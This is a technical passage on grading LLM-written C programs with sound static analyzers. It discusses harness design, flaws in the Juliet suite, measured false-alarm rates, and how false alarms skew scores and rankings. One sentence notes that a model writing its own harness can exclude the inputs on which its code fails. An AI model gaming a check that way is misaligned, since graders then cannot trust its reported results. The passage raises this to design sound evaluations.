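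Complete programs have a similar problem. A C program receives its command-line arguments as a count, `argc`, and an array of strings, `argv`. By default, Eva assumes that `argc` can have any value and that each pointer in `argv` may be null, without connecting the two. In practice, a program can safely read the string `argv[1]` after checking that `argc` is 2, but Eva still assumes that pointer may be null. Bühler and colleagues recommend writing a separate entry point that builds realistic arguments and then calls `main`.

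Embedded programs often read or write fixed memory addresses to communicate with hardware. Eva treats all such addresses as invalid unless the user declares a valid range. It would therefore raise an alarm at each of these accesses in a correct sensor driver written by an LLM, and the grader would need the hardware's memory map to remove the alarms.

An analyzer's models of library functions are another source of assumptions. When Black and Walia evaluated Astrée for NIST, its model of `alloca`, which reserves temporary memory, allowed the function to return a null pointer. Astrée raised alarms at the first use of the memory and stopped the analysis there. Black and Walia considered many of these alarms spurious. They also suspected that a model of `open` with the wrong return type had caused a series of alarms about lost digits. An analyzer with such a model raises the alarm on any submission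 that calls the function, however careful the rest of the code is.

The person who sets the task should decide the input assumptions before seeing any submissions. The task description needs to state the input ranges so that the model knows whether it has to handle an empty array. One harness written from that description then applies to every submission. If the model writes its own harness, it can exclude the inputs on which its code fails, which is why EVIDENT needs its extra checks. If the description does not say whether `n` can be 0, a division-by-zero alarm reveals a gap in the task, and the grader has to either clarify the task and collect new submissions or leave that alarm out of the score.

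The harness should also cover every input the task allows. In the Skein tutorial, the first clean analysis covers only one message. Bühler and colleagues then let each of the message's 80 bytes take any value from 0 to 255, so a single analysis covers every message of that length. A grader who gives Eva only the test inputs gets a proof that covers only those inputs.

### Undefined behavior that tests do not show

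A correct harness can still leave alarms on code that everyone believed to be right. The Frama-C manual gives a function that computes the absolute value of an `int` by replacing `x` with `-x` if `x` is negative. It works for every input except the smallest `int`, which few testers would think to try. On common machines that value is −2,147,483,648, and its positive counterpart is one more than the type can hold.

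Tests can also miss errors in handling failed memory allocations. `malloc` returns a null pointer if it can't provide the requested memory, and a program that writes to that null pointer has undefined behavior. Tests rarely run out of memory, so they rarely trigger this error, but Astrée correctly raises an alarm at the write if the program doesn't check the pointer first.

Even reference code written by specialists can have such errors, as the Juliet test suite shows. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software created the suite to evaluate analyzers, and version 1.3 contains more than 64,000 test cases in C and C++. Each has a "bad" function with a deliberate bug and one or more "good" functions with that bug fixed. An alarm about that bug in a good function should therefore be false.

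In 38 test cases about integer overflow, it was not. The good functions contain this check, where `data` is an `unsigned int`:

```c
if (abs((long)data) < (long)sqrt((double)UINT_MAX))
```

The check should let through only numbers below 65,535, whose squares fit into an `unsigned int`. But `abs` takes an `int`, so the compiler converts the value before the call. If `data` is 4,294,967,295, the largest `unsigned int`, common compilers turn it into −1. `abs` then returns 1, the check succeeds, and the square of `data` overflows. If `data` is 2,147,483,648, it becomes the smallest `int`, and the call to `abs` is undefined behavior. The check should have used `labs`, the version for `long` integers. Black and Walia report that Frama-C flagged the call and stopped the analysis in the good function, before it reached the bad one. They excluded the 38 cases from the evaluation.

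Maroneze describes a second mistake, in test cases about confused data types. Simplified, the good code looks like this:

```c
void *data;
{
    int intBuffer = 8;
    data = &intBuffer;
}
/* the program uses data here */
```

The variable `intBuffer` exists only inside the inner braces, so after the closing brace `data` points to a variable that no longer exists. In practice, the number 8 is often still in the same place in memory, so the program prints what the author expected. Maroneze's team fixed the tests by moving the declaration out of the inner block.

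Juliet's shared support code also has a flaw, which Black and Walia found while evaluating Astrée. The code reads a hexadecimal number into the variable `byte`, then uses `byte` without checking that the read succeeded. If the read fails, `byte` has no value. Using another tool, Black and Walia also found that a whole group of bad functions has undefined behavior earlier than intended. These functions create a pointer eight elements before the start of an array, and creating that pointer is undefined behavior even before the program reads or writes there.

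Maroneze considers the number of problems very small for a suite of this size and takes it as a sign of quality. Most of the good code is indeed correct, but NIST had already repaired about two dozen systematic problems for version 1.3, some of which Frama-C's alarms had revealed in an earlier evaluation. Reference solutions that nobody has checked with a sound analyzer may well contain more.

Juliet's *manifest*, the list of known bugs and their locations, was much less reliable. NIST had generated it largely from comments in the source code, and the evaluation uncovered thousands of errors in it:

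- **Missing bugs.** In 576 places, a program multiplies a number of elements by the size of an element to calculate how much memory it needs. The result can overflow, so the program reserves too little memory and later writes beyond its end. The list included the write but not the multiplication.
- **Bugs that did not exist.** The list had 26 entries for lost digits in code that reads a number directly into a `short` with the right format, and 72 entries for bugs that NIST had already fixed.
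- **Wrong locations.** For programs that free the same memory twice, the list gave the line of the first `free`, which is harmless, instead of the second.

A grader who compared alarms with this list would count Astrée's correct alarm at the second `free` as false and record a missed bug at the first. The 576 multiplications produce an unsigned result, so the standard defines what happens when it overflows, and Eva reports the overflow only if the user enables the option for it. The later write beyond the reserved memory is undefined behavior regardless of Eva's options.

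In another group of tests, the result depends on the machine. The program needs memory for a structure of two integers but requests only the size of a pointer. If pointers take 4 bytes, as on 32-bit systems, only the first integer fits. The manifest put the error at the write to the first integer, while Astrée and Frama-C reported the write to the second. On a typical 64-bit system, pointers take 8 bytes, so both integers fit and no test there can reveal the mistake. A grader therefore has to treat the target platform as part of the harness and set it to match the task.

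In a September 2019 presentation, Black still listed a dozen systematic problems to fix in Juliet's C source. Sound analyzers had, in effect, been testing the benchmark's reference answers. A grader who treats every alarm on a reference solution as false would have dismissed the alarms on the call to `abs`, and would then dismiss the same alarm if a model made the same mistake. Passing tests don't show that an alarm is false either, because they cover only the inputs that someone ran, on one machine and with one compiler. To call an alarm false, the grader needs an argument that covers every input the harness allows. For the addition in `mean`, it is enough to note that 100 readings of at most 1,000 add up to at most 100,000, which fits easily into an `int`.

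## False-alarm rates measured so far

To measure how often a sound analyzer raises false alarms, researchers need programs they know are free of runtime errors. Such collections are rare, so many published figures count all alarms without identifying how many are false. Studies also report alarms in different units, as a share of programs, a share of the places the analyzer checked, or a count for one large program.

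### Small test programs

Juliet comes closest to what a direct measurement needs because it has good and bad versions of each test. In 2018, Maroneze published results for Eva on the 29 categories of Juliet bugs that Eva can detect. A script analyzed the good and bad versions separately and gave each run one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| OK | Good version without alarms, or bad version with an alarm | 44,668 |
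| Imprecise | Good version with a false alarm | 751 |
| Unsound | Bad version without an alarm | 0 |
| Non-terminating | The program never ends | 3 |
| Timeout | The analysis took more than 30 seconds | 0 |

Maroneze reports a "precision" of 98.3%, which is 44,668 divided by the sum of the OK, imprecise and unsound runs. This figure combines runs on bad versions, which show whether Eva misses bugs, with runs on good versions, which are the only ones that can reveal false alarms. If half the runs are good versions, an analyzer that raised an alarm on every program would still score 50%.

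The *program false-alarm rate*, the share of error-free programs that trigger at least one alarm, is more useful for grading. Maroneze doesn't give separate totals for good and bad versions. If each test case contributed one good and one bad run, 22,711 of the 45,422 runs were of good versions, and the rate is 751/22,711, or 3.3%. That is twice the 1.7% a reader might infer from the published figure. If good versions made up 40% of the runs, the rate would be 4.1%.

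The 751 false alarms have far fewer causes, because Juliet repeats the same code patterns in many test cases. One cause is Eva's specification of `snprintf`, a library function that writes formatted text into a buffer. The specification doesn't guarantee that the text ends with the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, so Eva raises an alarm when the program later uses the string. The specifications of network functions cause other false alarms in some division tests. False alarms are therefore concentrated in certain groups of tests. Of three groups of stack-overflow tests that Maroneze lists, two have no imprecise runs and the third has 34 among 1,020. A set of tasks in which most solutions call `snprintf` could have a much higher false-alarm rate than Juliet as a whole.

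The 3.3% also depends on tuning. Maroneze's team let Eva keep up to 300 cases separate instead of joining them, a number they describe as an arbitrary compromise between precision and speed. They allowed infinities and NaN, and turned off the alarm for copying uninitialized data that the program never uses. They chose a more convenient model for `alloca` after confirming that it suited every Juliet test that calls the function. They also patched some tests, partly to correct mistakes in Juliet. A grader who runs Eva with default settings on unfamiliar code has none of these advantages. The current rate on Juliet may be lower, though, because Frama-C has since moved from version 18 to version 33.

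The team also enabled two optional abstract domains. The equality domain, which records that two expressions have the same value, eliminated false alarms in 184 tests. The sign domain, which records whether a number can be negative, zero or positive, removed 308 false alarms. It can represent "any `int` except 0", so it prevents the false alarm on NIST's guarded division. According to Black and Walia, many of Juliet's division tests have such a guard.

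The 184 is a count of tests and the 308 is a count of alarms, so they can't simply be added. If the 308 alarms were in 308 different tests, none of them among the 184, and nothing else in any of these tests drew an alarm, then 1,243 good versions would have drawn alarms without the two domains, a rate of 5.5% instead of 3.3%. The symbolic locations domain, which solves the problem of a condition on an array element, made no difference on Juliet. How much a domain helps depends on which patterns the programs contain.

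NIST used the same test suite to check whether the analyzers miss bugs. Astrée reported all 18,954 buggy sites that Black and Walia compared with its alarms in 28 groups of Juliet tests, and Eva reported all 18,826 sites in its own comparison. Black and Walia excluded some cases where they considered a tool's different behavior reasonable, such as those in which Astrée stopped at a call to `alloca` before reaching the bug. The results are good evidence of soundness, but they don't include a false-alarm rate.

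Subtracting the buggy sites from the 36,316 Astrée alarms that NIST processed leaves 17,362, but not all of these are false. In 1,450 cases, for example, a program wrote past the end of a buffer and then printed the buffer, so the print function also read past the end. Black and Walia considered the alarms about printing valid but did not add them to the list of known bugs because the list already included the write.

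Calculating a false-alarm rate per site would also require the number of sites without bugs. NIST had identified all sites in its previous evaluation but decided that the work was not worth repeating. Black and Walia therefore could not calculate whether the tools gave definite answers at 75% of sites, as the criteria required, and say only that they believe the tools did. AbsInt's *Astrée satisfies NIST's sound-analysis criteria* concludes from the same criteria that the false-alarm rate must be low, a stronger claim than NIST's data support.

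For Eva, NIST combined the warnings from four runs with different settings, for a total of 42,056. The first run did not use the sign domain, so its false alarms about guarded divisions stayed in the total even if other runs proved the divisions safe. Black and Walia acknowledge that combining the runs lost precision. With Astrée, they at first got about four times as many initialization-error alarms that matched no known bug. Most of the excess disappeared when they set Astrée to analyze certain loops pass by pass.

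### Large avionics programs

The lowest false-alarm counts come from an analyzer whose designers adapted it to one family of programs. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes this analyzer, an early version of Astrée. The programs control safety-critical equipment, and a tool generates most of their C code from diagrams drawn by engineers. Each program runs a loop that reads the sensors, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The code never allocates memory while running and uses pointers only to pass arguments to functions. The user tells the analyzer the range of each sensor input.

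The designers started with a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, and assumed that every alarm on it was false. Years of use don't prove that, but they make it plausible. The designers then repeated these steps:

1. Run the analyzer and choose some of its alarms.
2. Trace each alarm back to the place where the analysis lost the necessary information.
3. If an existing domain can express the missing fact, improve its rule for that operation or change the widening. If not, design a new domain.
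4. Test the change on small examples, then on the full program.

A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same pattern occurred in many places and one loss of information could cause many later alarms. For example, the generated code often stored the result of a test in a variable and used it later. The designers added a domain that relates such true-or-false variables to numbers, which removed dozens of false alarms. Letting it relate up to 36 of these variables at once removed more alarms but made it far too slow, while a limit of three worked well.

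On the main program, which has 132,000 lines, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 for some versions. Eleven alarms is one per 12,000 lines, down from one per 110. Blanchet and colleagues say they needed so few because, if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines drew false alarms, engineers would need several years of work to examine them by hand.

*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (Miné, 2012) reports that specialists eventually eliminated all false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines by adapting the analyzer to that code. This result cannot be used to predict how the same analyzer would perform on code its designers have never seen.

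Miné extended Astrée into a prototype called Thésée, which can analyze programs with several threads (parts that run in parallel and share memory). On an avionics program with 1.7 million lines and 15 threads, the early version raised 12,257 alarms, or about seven per thousand lines. Over 18 months of improvements, the number fell to 2,136, or about 1.3 per thousand lines. Miné had not investigated all the remaining alarms, so an unknown number may be true.

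Threads were only part of the difficulty. Thésée had inherited domains designed for control software, but this program also formats text, sorts lists and handles network protocols. One function, for example, adds up elapsed time, and proving that the total stays within bounds requires showing that it never exceeds the current clock value. The octagon domain handled assignments with two variables precisely, but this one involved three, so Miné added a rule for it. Other alarms remained because Thésée had no domain for linked lists or for the zero byte at the end of a C string. Both are common in ordinary C programs, so in this respect the program is closer to everyday code than the control software is.

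Both studies are out of date as measurements of Astrée, which AbsInt has since developed into a commercial product. Their method is still relevant, because anyone who adjusts an analyzer to a set of programs and then reports its alarms on the same programs will understate its false-alarm rate on other programs.

### Undecided checks in IKOS

IKOS gives a verdict for every check, so its results show the share it could not decide. In *IKOS* (2014), Brat, Navas and colleagues tested a buffer-overflow analysis on four flight programs. They wanted fewer than 10% false positives, and the undecided share was between 1% and 9%. They put the undecided share at about 20% for C Global Surveyor, NASA's earlier analyzer, and at 20% to 50% for the commercial PolySpace Verifier in their past experience.

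*Static Analysis using Abstract Interpretation*, a later set of NASA slides by Arthaud, gives results for a version of IKOS that also checks for division by zero, null pointers and uninitialized variables.

| Program | Undecided buffer checks, Brat and colleagues | Undecided checks of all kinds, Arthaud | Total checks, Arthaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paparazzi (drone autopilot) | 1% | 0% | 2,372 |
| Gen2 | 2% | 3% | 3,121 |
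| Arduplane | 6% | – | – |
| Aeroquad (quadcopter) | – | 6% | 2,908 |
| CASS | – | 19% | 254,452 |
| MNAV | – | 19% | 430 |
| FLTz (flight simulator) | 9% | 83% | 1,302,470 |

These percentages are not false-alarm rates, because an undecided check can be a real bug. Arthaud attributes some of the undecided checks in Aeroquad to writes to fixed hardware addresses, loops that convert their counter to another type, and array indexes that the program reads from another array. He describes the loop warnings as false positives.

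FLTz stands out, with 9% of checks undecided in one study and 83% in the other. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the later version checked more kinds of error and the two sources give different sizes for the program. The way IKOS counts checks probably matters too. FLTz has 14,501 instructions in compiled form, yet IKOS made 1.3 million checks on it, about 90 per instruction, compared with about one for every two instructions in Paparazzi. IKOS analyzes a function again each time the program calls it, and apparently counts the checks again too, so one difficult line in a function with many callers can produce hundreds of warnings. A grader who wants the share of places in the code that IKOS proved safe has to merge the repeated checks first.

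Paparazzi has no undecided checks, but its proved share is only 85%, because IKOS classified the other 352 checks (15%) as unreachable.

IKOS decided 97% of the checks in Gen2, but the remaining 93 warnings would make Gen2 fail a rule that requires a clean report. Of Arthaud's six programs, only Paparazzi would pass. The chances of passing are therefore very different for Juliet and Gen2, even though their rates are almost equal, at 3.3% and 3%.

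### Modules and whole systems

The Bosch study has more recent figures for Astrée. Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues analyzed three pieces of car software in up to four ways: as a complete system, as separate modules, as modules with contracts inferred by their framework, and with additional contracts written by experts. The table gives the number of alarms, with coverage in parentheses.

| Software | Complete system | Separate modules | With inferred contracts | With experts' contracts |
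|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, 17,000 lines | 131 (84%) | 131 (90%) | 108 (89%) | 102 (89%) |
| Braking, 6,000 lines | 21 (65%) | 92 (94%) | 12 (99%) | – |
| Cruise control, 7,000 lines | 190 (76%) | 304 (99.8%) | 301 (99.8%) | 173 (99.8%) |

Astrée's settings were the same throughout, so the differences come from the harness and the contracts. For the braking software, alarms rose from 21 to 92 when Astrée had to consider every possible input to each module, then fell to 12 once the contracts narrowed those inputs. The final analysis also reached almost all the code, while the analysis of the complete system had missed about a third.

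Some alarms remained because the contracts could not express why an error was impossible. In one case, the code divides by the difference between neighboring array elements. These elements always differ, but a contract could not state this, so Astrée warned about a division by zero. The driver-assistance total also includes alarms about special compiler functions that Astrée does not recognize and about intentional infinite loops. Excluding these two groups, the total is 49 for the complete system and 26 with all contracts.

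Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues did not sort these alarms into true and false ones. For a separate library of about a million lines, they report 10 to 100 alarms per module and estimate that about 10% of them should lead to a change in the code. This share of alarms cannot be converted into the share of correct programs that trigger an alarm. It also includes alarms on functions that fail only if a caller passes an unsuitable value. By that estimate, about nine in ten alarms did not call for a change, though the team considers 10% remarkably high for industrial use of such tools.

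### Files that the analyzer could not process

Failed analyses can affect a result more than alarms do. When Beg and colleagues ran Eva, it failed on 210 of their 355 files.

The mean of 0.29 alarms across the other 145 files implies 42 alarms. No file had more than three, so between 14 and 42 files had at least one. The share of files without alarms depends mainly on how the failures are counted.

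| Treatment of the 210 failures | Files without alarms |
|---|---|
| Count them as files without alarms | 88–96% |
| Leave them out | 71–90% |
| Count them as files that did not pass | 29–37% |

The first treatment rewards code that the tool cannot read, and the last can punish correct code. Leaving the failures out is better, but the remaining files may be easier than the excluded ones. If Eva fails more often on complicated programs, the average of 0.29 alarms is too low for the whole collection.

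Beg and colleagues do not explain the failures. An analysis can fail because of a syntax error, a missing header file or `main` function, or a language extension that the tool does not support. Only the syntax error is clearly a fault in the code. A grader can separate some of these cases by compiling each submission first. It should also report failures and timeouts next to the alarms, as Maroneze did for Juliet.

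Even Eva's successful analyses were often incomplete, with a median statement coverage of 81%. Beg and colleagues did not sort the 42 alarms into true and false ones, so it is unclear how many are false. WP had proved the programs in the CASP dataset, where the files come from, under the preconditions in their specifications. The plain C files lack those preconditions, so some alarms may concern inputs that the specifications exclude, and others may be false.

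### What carries over to AI-written code

None of these studies measured false alarms on a set of AI-written programs. CASP comes closest because Gemini helped repair some of its entries, but its programs come from public C files.

Small synthetic tests and embedded control software are favorable cases for an analyzer. Juliet's programs are short, most of their inputs are simple, and Maroneze notes that they do not represent large programs. The control software avoids dynamic memory, and Astrée's designers had years to adapt the tool to it. A C program that an LLM writes for an ordinary task may use `malloc`, linked lists, text formatting and recursion. Several of these features caused alarms in Juliet or in Miné's avionics program, and the 2003 and 2012 versions of Astrée did not support recursion. The program false-alarm rate on such code with default settings is therefore probably higher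 than 3.3%, but no measurement here shows by how much.

The rate could be lower for other tasks. A short function that works on a fixed array, with a harness that gives the exact input ranges, may be as easy to analyze as a Juliet test. To find out, a grader would have to take generated programs shown to be free of runtime errors by other means, such as a proof with WP, and analyze them with the same harness and settings as the submissions.

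## How false alarms distort scores and rankings

The simplest score for an LLM is the share of its programs for which the analyzer raises no alarms. This share depends both on how many of the programs are free of runtime errors and on how often the analyzer raises false alarms on the kind of code the LLM writes. A grader wants to know only the first, but the score combines the two.

### The clean share as a lower bound

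Let *q* be the share of a model's programs that are error-free. Let *a* be the model's program false-alarm rate, the share of those error-free programs that draw at least one alarm. Because the analyzer is sound, the clean programs are exactly the error-free ones without a false alarm:

score = *q* × (1 − *a*)

If 80 of 100 programs are error-free and half of those draw false alarms, only 40 programs are clean, meaning they draw no alarms, and the score is 0.40. The score can never exceed *q*, the true share of error-free programs, so it is a lower bound on *q*. A score of 0.40 proves that at least 40% of the programs are free of the errors the tool checks for, but the true share could be as high as 100%. If the analysis of some programs fails and the grader counts them as not clean, the score drops further and remains a lower bound.

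The programs with alarms are a mixture. A share of 1 − *q* have real errors, and a share of *qa* are error-free but drew a false alarm. The probability that a program with an alarm is error-free is therefore

*qa* / (1 − *q* + *qa*)

In the example, this is 40 out of 60, or two thirds. The result depends heavily on how good the model is. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 20% and varies only *q*.

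| Error-free programs (*q*) | Score | Programs with alarms that are error-free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 44% |
| 95% | 0.76 | 79% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 95% |

Five of every six programs with alarms have a real error for the weakest model, compared with one in twenty for the strongest. A grader who finds that most of a weak model's alarms are real therefore can't assume the same about a stronger model. Even at the false-alarm rate of about 3.3% estimated from Juliet, 77% of the programs with alarms would be error-free if *q* were 99%.

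The table also shows that no model can score above 0.80 when the false-alarm rate is 20%. At that rate, raising the share of correct programs from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the faulty ones but adds only three points to the score.

### How the order of two models can reverse

Suppose model A writes more error-free programs than model B, but in a style that draws more false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
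|---|---|---|
| Error-free programs (*q*) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Program false-alarm rate (*a*) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Programs with alarms that are error-free | 67% | 23% |

Model B ranks first, although twice as many of its programs have errors. If the two models had the same false-alarm rate, the order would be right, because the formula would multiply both values of *q* by the same number. With unequal rates, the better model A falls behind when

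(1 − *a* of A) / (1 − *a* of B) < (*q* of B) / (*q* of A)

If model B's rate is 20%, this happens when model A's rate exceeds 40%. When two models are close, a much smaller difference in false-alarm rates is enough. If 90% of A's programs and 88% of B's are error-free, and B's false-alarm rate is 10%, A falls behind once its own rate exceeds 12%.

Testing more programs makes the wrong ranking more certain, because it brings each score closer to *q*(1 − *a*), and those values are in the wrong order. With 100 programs per model, model A in the table has a little over a 10% chance of getting the higher score by luck. With 1,000, that chance is below one in a thousand.

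More programs do help if the models have equal false-alarm rates, because false alarms then only shrink the gap between their scores. If both rates were 50%, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.30 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, and the grader would need about four and a half times as many programs to separate the models with the same confidence.

### Why two models can have different rates

A better model may have a higher false-alarm rate because it solves harder tasks. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks, where 10% of correct solutions draw false alarms, and 40 hard ones, where 60% do. Model B solves only the easy tasks, so 54 of its programs are clean. Model A solves the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, which gives it 54 + 8 = 62 clean programs. Model A has a false-alarm rate of 22.5%, compared with 10% for model B, but it still ranks first because solving additional tasks can only add clean programs.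 The false alarms do reduce its lead from 20 points to 8.

If model A solves every task that model B solves, a reversal can therefore happen only if the two write different code for the tasks they both solve. Small differences in style can be enough, as with the loops that count down in steps of one and two. The choice of data structure probably matters more. For a task that stores up to 100 messages, one model might use a fixed array and another a linked list that allocates memory separately for each message. Both can be correct, but the list is much harder to analyze.

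Bühler and colleagues list dynamic allocation among the constructs that are difficult for static analyzers in general. Eva has limited support for it, and imprecision can build up quickly, as in their example of linked lists. This happens because a loop can call `malloc` any number of times, and the analyzer can't keep a separate description of each result. To ensure that the analysis ends, Eva can use one shared description for all the memory that the same call in the code allocates. Suppose a program builds a list in a loop and sets the field `count` to 0 in the first node and to a positive number in the others. The shared description allows 0 in every node, so Eva raises a false alarm if the program divides by the second node's `count`.

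Eva can also describe each piece of memory separately. This is more precise, but the analysis may never end if the allocation is inside a loop, so the user has to make sure that it isn't.

Recursion is another difficult case. Eva analyzes nested recursive calls only up to a limit, and beyond that it needs a user-written specification. If one model's program walks through a tree with a recursive function and another's uses a loop, the grader may have to write a specification for the first program only. A specification that is too vague leads to false alarms, and a wrong one can hide real errors.

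No published study appears to compare false-alarm rates on code from different LLMs, so the rates of 50% and 20% are invented. The formula shows that rankings can reverse, but not how often they do in practice.

### The penalty for length

A longer program has more sites where a false alarm can occur. Suppose each safe site has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the other sites. An error-free program with *n* sites then gets no alarms with probability 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.82 for 40 sites and 0.13 for 400.

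False alarms can put a model that makes no errors below one that gets most of its programs wrong. An error-free model that always writes programs with 400 sites would score 0.13, while a model that writes programs with 40 sites and gets one in five right would score 0.16.

Blanchet and colleagues found that one loss of information can cause many false alarms, so false alarms are not independent. If widening gives an index too high an upper bound, for example, the analyzer may raise an alarm at every array access that uses the index. The same number of false alarms therefore falls on fewer programs than it would if the alarms were independent, and more programs have none.

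If false alarms always came in groups of ten, with the same average number per site, an error-free program with 400 sites would still get two false alarms on average. But about one such program in five would get ten or more, and the rest would get none.

| Probability that an error-free program is clean | 40 sites | 400 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Independent false alarms | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Groups of ten | 0.98 | 0.82 |

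The penalty for length is much smaller but not zero. Real programs may not match either row, because group sizes vary and long programs are more likely to contain a linked list or a complicated loop. Extra code can also prevent false alarms. For example, a test that rejects values of `n` above 100 lengthens the program but narrows the interval of `n` for all the code after it.

### Three rules on the same four programs

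The other two grading rules, the alarm count and the proved share, do not fail a program for a single alarm, but they introduce other errors. The table shows the results of all three rules for four invented submissions for the same task. It shows the proved share calculated in two ways because the analysis of the third program stops early.

| Submission | Pass only if clean | Alarm count | Proved share of all sites | Proved share of reached sites |
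|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct: 40 sites, no alarms | Pass | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Long and correct: 400 sites, 12 false alarms with one cause | Fail | 12 | 97% | 97% |
| Short and broken: 40 sites, every run fails at the tenth | Fail | 1 | 22.5% | 90% |
| Padded and broken: one real error, 399 safe sites, most of them trivial | Fail | 1 | 99.75% | 99.75% |

The first rule treats the long correct program like the two broken ones. Ranking by alarm count is worse here, because it puts the long correct program last, even though its 12 alarms have a single cause. The program that fails on every run has only one alarm, because Eva determines that the error at the tenth site is certain and does not analyze the code after it.

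Two small examples from Bühler and colleagues show the same effect in real output, with Eva raising more alarms for the program that has fewer mistakes. The first program has two mistakes. It reads through a null pointer and on the next line divides by zero. Eva raises one alarm, for the read, because no execution reaches the division. The second program takes a number `x` between −10 and 10, reads element `x * x` of an array with 101 elements, and later divides by the value it read. The division is the only mistake, because most elements of the array are 0, and Eva correctly raises an alarm for it. Eva also raises a false alarm for the array read, because its interval for the index starts at −100 even though the index is always valid.

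After reporting a possible error, Eva continues the analysis as if the error had not happened. In the second program, this means treating the index as valid. This can prevent further alarms with the same cause, but only if Eva can record the assumption in its abstract domains. One cause can therefore produce one alarm or twelve, depending on how the program uses the value afterward.

The proved share has a different weakness, because code that is easy to prove safe inflates it. Without the padding, the last program in the table would have 40 sites, and Eva would prove 39 of them safe, or 97.5%. The 360 added safe sites raise this to 99.75% without fixing the error. A model can pad code unintentionally by copying data through several fixed arrays or repeating a simple calculation instead of using a function. Both add many sites that are easy to prove. Dividing the alarm count by the number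 of lines has the same flaw.

The result also depends on which sites the grader counts. *Comparing Transparent Static Analyzers with Open Verification Dashboard* (Goalard, Holter and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called *selectivity*, the number of checks an analyzer proved divided by the number it reached. It leaves out unreachable checks because the analyzer did not examine them directly. This makes sense for measuring an analyzer, but a grader that used it would give the third submission 90%, even though that program fails on every run.

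The shares of checks that different tools prove are not comparable either. Goalard and colleagues compared Goblint and Mopsa, two sound analyzers for C, and found that the list of checks depends on the tool. In one program, Goblint checked an integer conversion that Mopsa did not. Analyzers can also classify the same problem differently. If a program copies a string into a buffer that is too small, one tool may report a buffer overflow, while another may report that the call violates a requirement of `strcpy`.

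Only the first of the three rules gives a result with a definite meaning, because a pass is a proof. A program with an alarm count of 1 or a proved share of 99.75% may still fail. The clean share is therefore the best starting point for a score, despite its bias against long programs.

### Errors that draw no alarm

The lower bound depends on the assumption that no program with an error is clean. If a share *m* of the programs with errors are clean anyway, the formula becomes

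score = *q* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × *m*

If the analyzer misses 2% of faulty programs (*m* = 2%), model A's score rises only from 0.400 to 0.404 and model B's from 0.480 to 0.488. But about 1% of A's programs reported clean and 1.6% of B's would contain an error, so a clean report would no longer prove that a program has no errors. The score can exceed *q*, the true share of correct programs, if the analyzer misses more faulty programs than it wrongly flags correct ones.

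Some of these errors are of kinds that the analyzer does not check. Bühler and colleagues count 245 unspecified or undefined behaviors in the C99 standard, and Eva does not check all of them. One gap mentioned earlier, the order of function calls, can hide a division by zero:

```c
int d = 0;
int f(void) { d = 1; return 0; }
int g(void) { return 10 / d; }
int main(void) { return f() + g(); }
```

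The C standard does not specify whether the program calls `f` or `g` first, and calling `g` first leads to a division by zero. Eva analyzes only one order and does not warn about the choice. If it analyzes the order with `f` first, `d` is 1 at the division and Eva finds no error, although a compiler may produce a program that calls `g` first and crashes. With the option `-unspecified-access`, Eva can detect a related mistake, `y = x + x++`, but it gives no warning for `y = f() + x++`, even if `f` changes `x`.

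The strict aliasing rules are another gap. They forbid reading the bits of a `float` through a pointer to `int`, which programmers sometimes do. Bühler and colleagues explain that the problem has gone unnoticed in critical embedded code because engineers compile that code with most optimizations turned off. AI-written code for ordinary computers is often compiled with optimizations on, and the compiler may then rely on the rules and change what the program does. If one model breaks these rules more often than another, it has a higher *m*, and the score is biased in its favor.

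Eva also treats most `const` fields inside a structure as writable, so it misses some forbidden writes, and it does not prove that a program ends. Bühler and colleagues give an example in which `y` starts at 50 and a loop adds half the remaining distance to 100, rounded down, until `y` reaches 100. At 99, half the distance rounds down to 0, so the loop runs forever. An infinite loop is not a runtime error, so the program can be clean even though it never produces a result. A grader needs ordinary tests to catch such programs.

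Frama-C's parser can also accept faulty code. In *SuperTest and Frama-C*, Maroneze, Yaglamunov and Beemster (2022) report on a run of Frama-C on a commercial test suite for C compilers. They found no major problems but note that the parser tends to be too lenient because Frama-C leaves some checks to the compiler. A submission that is not valid C could therefore pass the analysis without an alarm, which is another reason to compile every program first.

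### Bugs in the analyzers

A bug in an analyzer can also make it miss an error that it is supposed to check for. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs* (2012), Cuoq, Monate and colleagues looked for such bugs in Frama-C using Csmith, which generates random C programs. Csmith's designers intended these programs to have no undefined behavior, and each program prints a checksum of its variables at the end.

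The team tested the value analysis, as Eva was then called, in two ways. First, they made it track a single value for each variable instead of a set, so that it had to compute the same checksum as the compiled program. Second, they ran it normally, translated its results for the end of the program into a C assertion, such as `x >= 3 && x <= 7`, and ran the program with that assertion added. If the assertion failed, the analyzer's sets had left out a value that occurred when the program ran.

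The tests led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C. Some of the bugs were in the value analysis, including the part that emits alarms. Not all the fixes concern grading, since 22 of the bug reports were about a plug-in that cuts a program down to the parts relevant to a given result. Cuoq and colleagues describe almost all the bugs as obscure. After the fixes, several months of computing time on random programs turned up no new bugs.

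The test programs had no unknown inputs, because the imprecision that such inputs cause can hide an analyzer's mistakes. A grading harness usually has many unknown inputs, so the tests are weaker evidence of how an analyzer behaves there. In *Randomly Testing a Static Analyzer*, Regehr expects that random programs would reveal similar bugs in other C analyzers. Frama-C also exposed five bugs in Csmith that had made it generate programs with undefined behavior.

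Later studies support Regehr's expectation. In *Constraint-Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024) generated C programs from logical formulas. Each program reaches an error exactly when its input satisfies the formula. If the formula has a solution, an analyzer that declares the program safe has missed an error. If it has no solution, any alarm is false. The team found 31 issues in 11 analyzers: 19 missed errors, 11 false alarms and one crash.

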